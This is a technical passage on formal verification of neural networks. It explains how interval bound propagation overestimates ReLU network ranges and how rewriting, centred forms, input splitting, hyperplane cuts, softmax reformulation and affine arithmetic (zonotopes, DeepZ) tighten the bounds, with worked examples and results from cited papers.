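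*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) applies this idea to whole networks. Before verification, the method removes the stable neurons and rebuilds the rest of the network as a smaller sequence of affine and ReLU layers. Falsely unstable neurons remain because the bounds do not show that they are safe to remove.

### What unstable neurons cost a verifier

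Exact verifiers treat the two states of an unstable neuron as separate cases. One common approach rewrites the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, describe an unstable neuron with a variable δ that is either 0 or 1:

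- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·δ
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces h = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h = 0. Stable neurons don't need a δ, so the number of binary variables equals the number of unstable neurons, as Tsay notes. With k unstable neurons there are 2ᵏ on-off patterns, and each falsely unstable neuron doubles that number.

Solvers rarely have to try every pattern. They first allow δ to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy, and split it into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1 only where the resulting bound is too weak. However, l and u appear in the constraints, so loose limits weaken this bound too. Eliminating δ leaves h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For the neuron ReLU(y1 − 3) with computed interval [−3, 1], this is h ≤ (z + 3)/4. Even if z is known to be at most −1, the constraint allows h to be as large as 1/2.

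Fixing one neuron's state can make another neuron stable. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, x1 lies in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1]. Two hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x2 − x1), and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b). IBP bounds a − b by [−1, 2], so this last neuron appears unstable. In the branch where b is inactive, the interval becomes [0, 2], so the neuron is stable and the solver does not need to split on it. Each such dependency between two neurons rules out a quarter of all on-off patterns.

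The neuron in this example is never inactive. Since x1 is not negative, x1 + x2 is at least x2 − x1, so a is at least b for every input and the true range of a − b is [0, 2]. The neuron is therefore stable, and a bound that kept the relation between a and b would have made the split unnecessary in both branches. Botoeva and colleagues report that their verifier is at least ten times as fast as competing tools, but it also splits the input box and uses tighter bounds than IBP, so dependencies account for only part of that gain.

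Describing single ReLUs more precisely does not solve the problem. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, use a method that already describes each ReLU exactly with quadratic constraints. To tighten its results for ReLU networks, they add constraints that link several neurons and narrow each neuron's interval.

### Growth per layer with random weights

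Clipping halves the average growth per layer, even though not every interval is symmetric about zero. Shi and colleagues prove this from the symmetry of the random weights. Reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights turns its interval [l, u] into [−u, −l], and both versions are equally likely. For example, the ReLU keeps 3 of the 4 units of width in [−1, 3] and 1 of the 4 in [−3, 1]. It keeps all of [1, 5] and none of [−5, −1]. Each pair keeps one full width in total, so the average is half, whether the neurons are stable or not. The proof assumes that the biases (the constants an affine layer adds) are zero and that the weights are independent of the incoming intervals, which is reasonable before training but not after it.

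The combined factor is n/2 times the average absolute weight. For Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, it equals √(n/π), or about 0.56√n, which matches the growth Shi and colleagues measured.

Clipping halves the growth of the computed box per layer, but it also shrinks the true range, so the bounds tighten by less than half. In a box so small that no neuron switches between active and inactive, about half of the neurons are inactive, and the true range stays roughly constant from layer to layer instead of growing by a factor of √2. The factor by which each layer overestimates the range therefore falls from 0.80√n to 0.56√n. For five layers of width 100, the computed box is about 1,000 times too wide, compared with about 4,000 times in the linear network.

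A similar estimate shows why false instability is so common in untrained networks. Suppose each weighted sum in one layer has an interval close to [−r, r]. Clipping changes the interval to [0, r], with centre and radius r/2. In the next layer, each centre is a sum of terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it is typically about 0.71r from zero. The radii add without cancellation to 0.56√n·r. For n = 576 that is 13.5r, so a neuron counts as stable only if its centre is 19 times as far from zero as usual.

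IBP therefore classifies nearly every neuron in such a layer as unstable, regardless of what the network computes. Shi and colleagues observe the same at the start of training. In a network without biases, smaller initial weights don't help, because they shrink the intervals' centres and radii by the same factor.

### Unstable neurons after training

Training with IBP changes this almost completely. Shi and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. They varied its batch normalization, which can shift each neuron's values by their mean, rescale them by their spread, or do both. The share of unstable neurons below is 100 per cent minus the active and inactive shares. Verified error is the percentage of test images without a proof of correct classification.

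| Normalization | Active (%) | Inactive (%) | Unstable (%) | Verified error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 90.6 | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| Shift only | 13.5 | 84.7 | 1.8 | 68.1 |
| Rescaling only | 16.9 | 80.4 | 2.7 | 67.8 |
| Both | 21.3 | 75.9 | 2.8 | 65.6 |

IBP training achieves this stability mostly by making neurons inactive. An inactive neuron's output interval has zero width, so it adds nothing to the next layer's radius, while an active neuron passes on its full width. The network with the lowest verified error has the most active neurons and slightly more unstable ones, so reducing the number of unstable neurons is not a sufficient training goal.

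For ordinarily trained networks, the best comparison comes from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness. *CTBENCH* counts the neurons that switch between active and inactive across 50 noisy versions of each input. This count can miss neurons that switch only at rare inputs, so it is a lower limit on the number of truly unstable neurons. The IBP count is an upper limit, so the difference between the two is the largest possible number of neurons that IBP wrongly counts as unstable.

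On handwritten digits, ordinary training left far more switching neurons than either adversarial training or training with bounds. At a perturbation size of 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method. For the networks trained with bounds, the sampled counts nearly matched the IBP counts, so few of their neurons can be falsely unstable.

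These shares describe whole networks and do not show which layers contain the unstable neurons. IBP already computes every l and u, so counting the neurons it classifies as unstable in each layer of a particular network takes almost no extra computation. False instability may begin at the layer where the gap between this count and the sampled count suddenly rises.

The benchmark also shows how much the difference affects a branching verifier. At a perturbation size of 0.1, attacks failed to change the correct label on 98.97 per cent of the digits for an adversarially trained network, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. For the IBP-trained network, attacks failed on 98.27 per cent, and the verifier proved 98.26 per cent robust. The networks differ both in how tight their bounds are and in how many neurons switch, so the comparison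 does not separate the two causes.

In *CTBENCH*, by Mao and colleagues, networks with more inactive neurons were sometimes more accurate, although Shi and colleagues had expected too many inactive neurons to harm accuracy by reducing the network's capacity. In the ordinarily trained digit network in *CTBENCH*, an unperturbed image activates 43 per cent of the neurons. At a perturbation size of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP, two newer methods that combine IBP with adversarial attacks during training, switched off even more neurons than IBP but had higher ordinary and certified accuracy. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP and had slightly higher accuracy on both measures.

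## Rewriting, splitting and centred forms

Classical interval analysis has methods that tighten the bounds without changing the function, as training a network for tight bounds does. Rewriting replaces a formula with an equivalent one that repeats fewer variables. Splitting cuts the input box into smaller boxes and bounds the function on each. A centred form takes the function's value at one point and bounds how much the function can differ from that value over the box.

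### Formulas that use each variable once

Alefeld and Mayer evaluate x/(1 − x) for x in [2, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives [2, 3]/[−2, −1] = [−3, −1], while the true range is [−2, −3/2]. Dividing the numerator and denominator by x turns the formula into 1/(1/x − 1). Here x occurs only once, and interval arithmetic gives exactly [−2, −3/2].

The proof of Moore's single-occurrence theorem works through a formula from the inside out. The interval for a single variable is exact. When an operation combines two subexpressions, they share no variable, so every value of one can occur with every value of the other. If both intervals are exact, the interval rule gives the exact range of the result.

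The theorem requires continuity because the range of a discontinuous function can have gaps, which an interval cannot represent. Let s(x) be −1 for negative x and 1 otherwise. For x in [−1, 1], s(x) takes only the values −1 and 1, but the smallest interval containing both is [−1, 1]. Squaring that interval gives [0, 1], although s(x)² is always 1. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations are continuous, but networks that round their activations to a few levels are not.

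Factoring helps even when some variables still repeat. For any intervals a, b and c, the interval a(b + c) lies inside ab + ac. Every number in a(b + c) has the form α(β + γ) = αβ + αγ, with the same α in both products, while ab + ac allows a different α in each. With a = [−1, 1], b = 1 and c = −1, the factored form gives 0 and the expanded form gives [−2, 2]. Alefeld and Mayer note that the two forms are equal if a is a single number, or if b and c lie on the same side of zero.

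Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, evaluates x² − x for x in [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], eight times as wide as the true range [−1/4, 0]. Factoring the expression as x(x − 1), the form that Kearfott evaluates, only halves the computed width. Completing the square gives (x − 1/2)² − 1/4, where x occurs once. This form is exact if the program squares the interval as a single operation instead of multiplying it by itself.

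Merging two affine layers is the same kind of rewriting, but a ReLU between them prevents it. Csendes suggests that a single hidden layer avoids the dependency problem because each input is then multiplied by only one weight, but the paper's own example, a network with one hidden layer that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is a counterexample. For x in [0, 1], its bounds are as loose as those of x − x.

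### Rewriting softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores, called logits, into positive numbers that add up to 1. Classifiers use it to produce class probabilities, and transformers use it in their attention layers to decide how much weight each part of the input gets. Output i is

exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The logit xᵢ occurs in both the numerator and the denominator. For two logits in [−1, 1], the numerator lies in [0.37, 2.72] and the denominator in [0.74, 5.44], so the plain quotient gives about [0.07, 3.7]. No probability can be 3.7. The documentation of a formally verified implementation, LeanCert's *Verified Softmax and LogSumExp*, describes this problem and avoids it by dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(xᵢ):

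1 / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ − xᵢ)), where j runs over the other logits

With two logits, the difference lies in [−2, 2] and the result is about [0.12, 0.88]. Each logit now occurs once, so this range is exact.

With more logits, xᵢ occurs in every exponent, but the bounds remain exact. Factoring out exp(−xᵢ) gives a formula that uses each logit once, and factoring doesn't change the interval because exponentials are positive. Output i is largest when xᵢ is at its upper limit and all the other logits are at their lower limits. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used these bounds, computing them through logarithms for numerical stability. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that independent score intervals cannot give tighter bounds.

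Further improvement has to come from relations between the logits. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) states its bounds in terms of the differences xⱼ − xᵢ, so a program can use tighter limits on those differences if it has them. Suppose x₁ = p and x₂ = p + 0.1q, with p and q in [−1, 1]. The separate intervals allow any difference in [−2.1, 2.1], which bounds the first softmax output by [0.11, 0.89]. Subtracting the formulas first leaves 0.1q, which tightens the bound to [0.475, 0.525]. When an affine layer produces the logits, a program can do this by subtracting rows of weights, as it would to compare class scores.

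Krukowski and colleagues extend the idea to products of softmax outputs, which they need for bounding the error of a linear approximation. They multiply out the sums in the denominators and combine the exponents before bounding them, so that shared terms can cancel. Expanding usually loosens interval bounds, but not when the intervals are non-negative. However, a product of two outputs then requires a sum over all pairs of classes.

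Exact bounds on each softmax output don't give exact bounds on a weighted sum of the outputs. If p1 and p2 are the two outputs for logits in [−1, 1], bounding 3·p1 + 2·p2 term by term gives about [0.60, 4.40]. But p1 + p2 = 1, so the sum equals 2 + p1 and lies in about [2.12, 2.88]. Attention layers compute weighted sums like this one.

In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) find the exact minimum of such a sum over a box of logits, with fixed weights. As one exponential y = exp(xⱼ) varies, the sum has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), which only rises or only falls, so the minimum is at a corner of the box. A box of K logits has 2ᴷ corners, but they prove that, after sorting the weights, only K + 1 corners need to be checked. Each of these corners has the logits with the smallest weights at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits.

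They added this step to a verifier based on linear bounds and tested it on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In a network that reads each image as 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images proved robust to pixel perturbations of 0.03 rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. Their bound is the tightest possible from the logit intervals alone, so most of the remaining looseness must come from elsewhere, for example from ignored relations between logits.

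### How quickly the excess shrinks

Most formulas cannot avoid repeating variables, so it matters how fast the excess width falls as the input box shrinks. A method has order s if its excess width is at most C·wˢ on every small box of width w in a given region. Neumaier stresses that the constant C must not depend on where the box lies, because splitting produces boxes with many different centres.

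Plain interval evaluation has order 1 because each operation multiplies widths by at most a constant. The width of a sum is the sum of the widths, and the width of a product ab is at most |a| times the width of b plus |b| times the width of a, where |a| is the largest absolute value in a. The whole computed width, including its excess, is therefore at most a constant times the input width w. This argument fails near singular points. For example, the square root of [h, 3h] has width about 0.73√h, which exceeds any fixed multiple of the input width 2h when h is small enough.

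A centred form achieves order 2. Choose a centre c and write

f(x) = f(c) + s(x)·(x − c)

where s(x) is the slope of the straight line between the points of the graph at c and x. If an interval S contains all these slopes for x in an interval X, then f(x) lies in f(c) + S·(X − c). By the mean value theorem, an interval that contains the derivative everywhere on X will do for S, and this version is called the mean-value form.

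To prove the order, let c be the midpoint of X, and let M and m be the largest and smallest absolute values in S. The form has width M·w. If S does not contain zero, all the slopes have the same sign and f changes by at least m·w between the ends of X, so the excess is at most (M − m)·w. If S contains zero, M is no larger than the width of S. In both cases the excess is at most w times the width of S. For a smooth function, plain evaluation of the slope formula gives S a width of at most a constant times w, so the excess is at most a constant times w². With several inputs, the form has one slope term per input.

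The function f(x) = x(1 − x) is increasing on [0.2 − h, 0.2 + h] for h up to 0.3, so its range there has width 1.2h. Plain interval evaluation gives width 2h for h up to 0.2. The derivative 1 − 2x lies in [0.6 − 2h, 0.6 + 2h], so the mean-value form gives width 2h(0.6 + 2h) = 1.2h + 4h².

| h | True width | Plain evaluation | Mean-value form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
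| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.0124 |

Plain evaluation remains 67 per cent too wide however small h becomes, while the relative excess of the mean-value form goes to zero. On wide intervals the mean-value form can be worse than plain evaluation, as in the first row and as Neumaier warns. Both methods give intervals that contain the true range, so a program can compute both and intersect them.

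Slopes give a tighter form than derivatives. In this example the slope is 0.8 − x, which varies half as much as the derivative, so the width falls to 1.2h + 2h². Moving the centre can tighten the bounds further. With c at the left end of the interval, x − c is never negative. For h below 0.3 the slopes are all positive, so f(c) is the exact minimum. Centring at the right end gives the exact maximum. A bicentred form uses two centres, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Neumaier reports that it often gives the exact range of a polynomial on a narrow box away from stationary points (points where the derivative is zero).

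Near a stationary point, order 2 is less useful. Over [0.5 − h, 0.5 + h], the true range of x(1 − x) has width h², while the mean-value form has width 4h², which is four times as wide for every h. Alefeld and Mayer cite a proof by Hertling that no form has an order above 2 in general, although higher orders are possible in special cases.

### Splitting the input box

Splitting divides the input box into smaller boxes, bounds the function on each, and takes the smallest interval that contains all the results. Given these orders, cutting each input's interval into k equal pieces divides the excess by about k with plain evaluation, or by about k² with a centred form.

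Which input to cut matters a great deal. In the example network, IBP gives y1 an upper limit of 4, while the true maximum is 2. Cutting x1 into any number of pieces leaves that limit at 4, because the last piece always contains x1 = 1, where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each still reach 2.

Splitting the interval for x2 into k equal pieces lowers the upper bound on h1 + h2. On a piece [a, a + 2/k], the computed maximum of h1 is 1 + a + 2/k and that of h2 is 1 − a, so the bound on their sum is 2 + 2/k on every piece. This gives 3 with two pieces, 2.2 with ten and 2.01 with 200.

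Only cuts in x2 help, because all the excess width of y1 comes from the cancelling paths from x2. For two affine layers, the part of output i's excess radius that comes from input j is

(|W₂||W₁| − |W₂W₁|)ᵢⱼ · rⱼ

The best input to split is the one with the largest value, though in a ReLU network this is only a guide, and the calculation should leave out neurons that IBP shows to be inactive. For y1, the value is 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, so x2 is the one to split. Choosing the input with the strongest influence on the output would wrongly pick x1, because y1 equals 2·x1 when both neurons are active. If the values don't clearly favour one input, a program can try halving each input in turn and keep the split that tightens the bounds most, which takes two IBP runs per input.

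The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of n inputs once produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for five inputs but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, starts by splitting each of a pendulum's two state variables into 16 pieces, which gives 256 boxes. With 16 pieces per variable, ten variables would give about a trillion boxes. Davydov also describes an adaptive scheme that splits a box further only if the check fails on it.

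A higher order of convergence reduces the number of boxes, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Reducing the excess by a factor of 100 takes about 100 pieces per input with plain evaluation and 10 with a centred form. For five inputs, that is 10 billion boxes with plain evaluation and 100,000 with a centred form.

Adaptive splitting has another problem near a minimum, where a smooth function is nearly flat. Suppose a search discards a box once its lower limit exceeds the best value found so far. At distance d from the minimizer, the function has typically risen by an amount proportional to d², so the search keeps a box of width w if d² is smaller than about wˢ. The number of boxes it keeps is then proportional to w^((s/2 − 1)n). This number grows as the boxes shrink if the order s is 1, and stays roughly constant if s is 2, although the constant is exponential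 in the number of inputs n. Neumaier attributes this analysis to Kearfott and Du, who call the problem the cluster effect.

### Cuts along hyperplanes

Axis-parallel cuts can fail even when a network has only two inputs. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) for x and y in [0, 1]. Its output is the larger of x and y, which never exceeds 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. After any number of axis-parallel splits, the box containing the corner x = y = 1 still includes points on both sides of the line y = x, so the neuron that computes ReLU(y − x) remains unstable. If that box has side d, IBP's upper bound on it is 1 + d, so IBP never proves the bound of 1, however many splits are made.

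Cutting the input region along the diagonal y = x shows that the output is at most 1, because the network outputs y on one side and x on the other, and both are at most 1. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such cuts automatically. It selects an unstable neuron, bounds its weighted sum by linear functions of the inputs, and uses those functions as cutting planes. The neuron is active in one region and inactive in another. If the two linear bounds differ, a third region may remain between them, where the neuron's state is undecided.

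DCut handles a region with a slanted side by introducing new input coordinates with one axis perpendicular to the cut. It solves small linear programs to find the limits of the new coordinates, then bounds the network in those coordinates. But a box in the new coordinates can be too large, and in the example it gives an upper limit of only 3/2. DCut therefore bounds the network again in the original coordinates, still treating the neuron as active, and gets the exact limit of 1.

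The same approach works on y1 in the example network. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut the input square into four triangles, in which y1 equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. None of these expressions exceeds 2 anywhere in the square, so y1 is at most 2, a bound that cannot be proved by splitting the range of x2 into any finite number of pieces.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' tool, which splits one input at a time. They used the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53 per cent of cases. In one case it verified 17,532 subproblems to ReluVal's 621,592, and in another 64 to ReluVal's 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.58 per cent of cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. The average depth of its subproblems (the number of cuts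 that led to them) was lower than ReluVal's in 45.82 per cent of cases.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the diagonal cuts, since DCut also uses a linear relaxation from a later tool, Neurify. DCut also isn't guaranteed to finish in general. Still, the 500-fold reduction makes diagonal cuts worth trying when a property depends on a relation between inputs, which is where Hjort and Rezine suspect they work best.

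### Centred forms on networks

A centred form for a network needs bounds on its Jacobian, the matrix of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as

W_L · D_{L−1} · ... · D₁ · W₁

where each D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of one layer's activation functions. A ReLU has slope 1 if it is active and 0 if it is inactive, so an unstable neuron gets the slope interval [0, 1]. Davydov's algorithm first runs IBP to find each neuron's input interval, converts it to a slope interval, and multiplies the matrices with interval arithmetic. For an activation function whose slope only increases, such as softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), the slopes at the two ends of the input interval are enough. For tanh, the algorithm takes the smallest and largest slope within the interval.

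In the example network both neurons are unstable, so their slopes s1 and s2 each lie in [0, 1]. The derivative of y1 is s1 + s2 with respect to x1, and s1 − s2 with respect to x2. Their intervals are [0, 2] and [−1, 1]. At the centre (0, 0) the network outputs y1 = 0, so the mean-value form gives

0 + [0, 2]·[−1, 1] + [−1, 1]·[−1, 1] = [−3, 3]

IBP gives [0, 4], and the intersection is [0, 3]. This is tighter than either bound alone but 50 per cent wider than the true range [0, 2]. For y2, the centred form also gives [−3, 3], while IBP's [−2, 2] is exact.

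The Jacobian bounds also have a dependency problem. The pairs (s1 + s2, s1 − s2) fill a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the interval Jacobian replaces this square with the smallest box that contains it. The upper limit of 3 combines the derivatives 2 and 1, which cannot occur together because the first requires s1 = s2 = 1 and the second requires s1 = 1 and s2 = 0. In deeper networks, repeated interval matrix products widen the slope intervals layer by layer, as IBP does with the neuron intervals. Davydov notes that both steps are conservative on large boxes.

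The mean-value form does not converge quadratically if the shrinking box stays centred on a kink, the point where a ReLU switches. The proof of quadratic convergence requires the slope interval to narrow with the box, but across a kink it remains [0, 1] at every scale. For ReLU(x) on [−h, h], the form gives [−h, h], while the true range is [0, h]. The example network has no biases, so scaling its inputs by h scales its outputs by h. On the box [−h, h]², the true range of y1 is [0, 2h], IBP gives [0, 4h] and the mean-value form gives [−3h, 3h], so the excess is proportional to h for both methods.

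The centred form is exact when IBP shows that every neuron is stable on the box. Each slope is then 0 or 1, so the Jacobian contains numbers rather than intervals and the network is affine. For example, if x1 is in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 is in [−0.1, 0.1], both weighted sums lie in [0.4, 0.8]. Both neurons are therefore active, and the derivatives of y1 with respect to x1 and x2 are 2 and 0. At the centre y1 is 1.2, so the form gives 1.2 ± 2 × 0.1 = [1.0, 1.4], which is the true range. IBP gives the wider interval [0.8, 1.6].

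On such a box, the width of IBP's interval is the true width divided by the local tightness, however small the box is. The mean-value form avoids this loss but requires more computation. Multiplying from the input side, as Davydov does, requires a column for each input. For a network with many inputs and few outputs, starting from the output side takes less computation because it requires only a row for each output.

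Boxes of practical size rarely avoid every kink. Csendes tested a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, and counted the images for which at least one ReLU had an input interval containing zero:

| Width of the input intervals | Images with a ReLU interval containing zero |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,178 |
| 0.01 | 2,389 |
| 0.001 | 310 |
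| 0.0001 | 32 |

A common test for this task perturbs inputs by up to 0.1 in either direction, which gives intervals of width 0.2. Larger networks have more kinks to avoid.

With few inputs, splitting can confine the problem to a small part of the box. Cutting the example's input square into four equal squares and applying the mean-value form to each gives an upper limit for y1 above 2 only in the two squares that contain (1, 1) and (1, −1), where it is 2.5. Cutting those two into four again leaves one square at each corner with a limit above 2, now 2.25. Each round halves the excess and adds eight squares, so the limit is below 2.01 after 52 squares in all. Slicing x2 and using IBP takes 200 pieces to reach 2.01, because every slice has the same excess and adaptive splitting can't discard any.

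## Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

A centred form uses a network's linear behaviour, but it needs separate bounds on the network's derivatives. Affine arithmetic builds up the linear part during the layer-by-layer calculation. It writes every quantity as a linear function of the original uncertainties plus an error, so terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the bounds. Affine layers add no excess width, but unstable ReLUs still do, and the final interval is sometimes wider than IBP's.

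### Affine forms and noise symbols

Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, write an uncertain quantity x as an affine form:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + ... + xₙεₙ

The coefficients x₀ to xₙ are known numbers. Each εᵢ is a noise symbol, an unknown number between −1 and 1 that stands for one independent source of uncertainty. The interval for x has centre x₀ and radius |x₁| + ... + |xₙ|. Conversely, an input with the interval [4, 6] becomes 5 + ε₁, where ε₁ is a new noise symbol.

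Quantities that share a symbol depend on each other. Comba and Stolfi give the example

- x = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄
- y = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄

Here x lies in [6, 14] and y in [12, 28]. Both shared symbols, ε₁ and ε₄, move x and y in opposite directions, so a large x tends to go with a small y. The possible pairs (x, y) fill an octagon with exactly half the area of the rectangle that the two intervals form.

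Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant act on the coefficients symbol by symbol, so every coefficient of x − x is zero and 3x − x equals 2x. These cancellations are sound because, at any point in the calculation, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols gives every form its true value at once, as Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) state in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*. Interval arithmetic guarantees only that each quantity lies in its own interval.

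### Why affine layers cause no wrapping

A vector of affine forms can be written as c + Gε, where c holds the centres, G the coefficients, and ε the noise symbols. As the symbols range over [−1, 1], the vector fills a zonotope, which is a cube stretched, tilted or flattened by a linear map and then shifted by c. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon symmetric about its centre, with up to two sides per symbol. If no two coordinates share a symbol, the zonotope is a box.

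An affine layer with weights W and constants b turns the vector into

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε

An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope, which is exactly the set of values the layer can produce from the first. If the input has coefficients G, the coefficients after two affine layers are W₂W₁G. For an input box of radius r, affine arithmetic therefore gives the exact output radius, |W₂W₁|r, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. IBP would also give the exact radius if the two layers were first merged into one, but affine arithmetic doesn't need that step.

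After eight rotations of the square by 45 degrees, affine arithmetic returns the original square, while repeated boxing makes it 16 times as wide. For five random orthogonal layers of width 100, affine arithmetic gives the true radius of about 8, while IBP gives 32,000. The program still computes intervals to identify unstable ReLUs, but it does not replace the zonotope with them.

### Nonlinear operations and new symbols

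A nonlinear operation does not produce an affine form, so the program approximates the operation by a linear function and bounds the error over the whole input range. It then adds a new noise symbol whose coefficient is that bound.

*Affine Arithmetic* (De Figueiredo and Stolfi, 2002) gives the example of (10 + x)(10 − x) with x in [−2, 2]. Substituting x = 2ε₁ gives 100 − 4ε₁², because the linear terms cancel. The standard affine multiplication rule bounds the quadratic term by ±4, so the result is 100 + 4ε₂, or [96, 104]. Interval arithmetic gives [64, 144], and the true range is [96, 100]. For x in [−u, u], the width is 2u² with affine arithmetic, 40u with interval arithmetic and u² for the true range.

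The remaining factor of two comes from treating ε₁² as if it could be negative. A program with a special rule for squares would replace −4ε₁² with −2 + 2ε₂ and get the exact range.

The new symbol ε₂ is a function of ε₁, but later steps treat it as independent. Comba and Stolfi therefore advise computing a repeated subexpression only once. Evaluating x² twice would introduce two error symbols, and their errors could no longer cancel.

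### The ReLU step

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to neural networks in a verifier called DeepZ. If a neuron is always active, its output h has the same affine form as its weighted sum z, and if it is always inactive, h is 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose bounds l and u on z satisfy l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

Suppose the approximation has slope λ, between 0 and 1. The difference ReLU(z) − λz equals −λl at z = l, falls to 0 at z = 0, and rises to (1 − λ)u at z = u. It therefore ranges from 0 to the larger of its two end values. Increasing λ raises the value at l and lowers the value at u, so the range is smallest when they are equal:

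−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l)

The difference then lies between 0 and −ul/(u − l). Shifting the line up by half of this amount leaves an error of the same size in either direction:

h = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Singh and colleagues derive the same step by minimizing the area of the parallelogram that contains all pairs (z, h). Stolfi and de Figueiredo had already shown that, for a function of one variable, minimizing the largest error also minimizes this area. The parallelogram's area is −ul, which is always twice the area of the smallest triangle containing the bent line. For [−2, 2], the parallelogram has half the area of IBP's rectangle.

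IBP treats the neuron's whole output radius, u/2, as independent of everything else, while DeepZ's step treats only μ this way. The ratio of μ to u/2 is |l|/(u − l), which is 1/2 for a symmetric interval and 1/6 for [−1, 5].

### The steering network and the example network

In Wang and colleagues' steering network, the distance is x = 5 + ε₁ and the angle is y = 3 + 2ε₂. The weighted sum 2x + 3y = 19 + 2ε₁ + 6ε₂ is always positive, so this neuron keeps its form. The other sum, x − y = 2 + ε₁ − 2ε₂, lies in [−1, 5]. With λ = 5/6 and μ = 5/12, its ReLU becomes

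25/12 + (5/6)ε₁ − (5/3)ε₂ + (5/12)ε₃

Subtracting this from the first neuron's form gives the steering angle:

203/12 + (7/6)ε₁ + (23/3)ε₂ − (5/12)ε₃

Its interval is about [7.67, 26.17]. Angles below 7 are unsafe, so this proves that the network is safe, which IBP's interval of [6, 27] could not do.

In the example network, x1 and x2 already range over [−1, 1] and can serve as noise symbols themselves. Both z1 and z2 have the interval [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 1/2:

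- h1 = 1/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 + ε₃/2
- h2 = 1/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + ε₄/2
- y1 = h1 + h2 = 1 + x1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2
- y2 = h1 − h2 = x2 + ε₃/2 − ε₄/2

This gives [−1, 3] for y1 and [−2, 2] for y2. The input x2 correctly cancels in y1, but the interval for y1 is still as wide as IBP's [0, 4]. Neither interval contains the other, so their intersection, [0, 3], is tighter than both, and it still contains the true range [0, 2].

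The two error symbols account for all the excess width of y1. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, their true values are ε₃ = |x1 + x2| − 1 and ε₄ = |x1 − x2| − 1. The upper limit of 3 requires both to be 1, but ε₃ is 1 only if the inputs are equal, and ε₄ only if they have opposite signs. Their sum is never positive, so y1 never exceeds 1 + x1. The computed bound misses this because it treats the errors as independent, which brings back the dependency problem.

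### A flatter slope

Krukowski and colleagues use a ReLU rule with a parameter τ between 0 and 1. Rewritten in terms of l and u, their rule has slope λ = τu/(u − l) and error radius (1 − λ)u/2. Setting τ = 1 gives DeepZ's step, and τ = 0 gives the same interval as IBP. Based on experiments, they recommend τ = u/(u − l), which squares DeepZ's slope. The error radius is then 1 + u/(u − l) times DeepZ's, so between one and two times as large.

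| ReLU rule | Slope on [−2, 2] | Error radius on [−2, 2] | y1 | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 1 | [0, 4] | [6, 27] |
| Krukowski and colleagues | 1/4 | 3/4 | [−0.5, 3.5] | [7.39, 26.31] |
| DeepZ | 1/2 | 1/2 | [−1, 3] | [7.67, 26.17] |
| True range | | | [0, 2] | [8, 26] |

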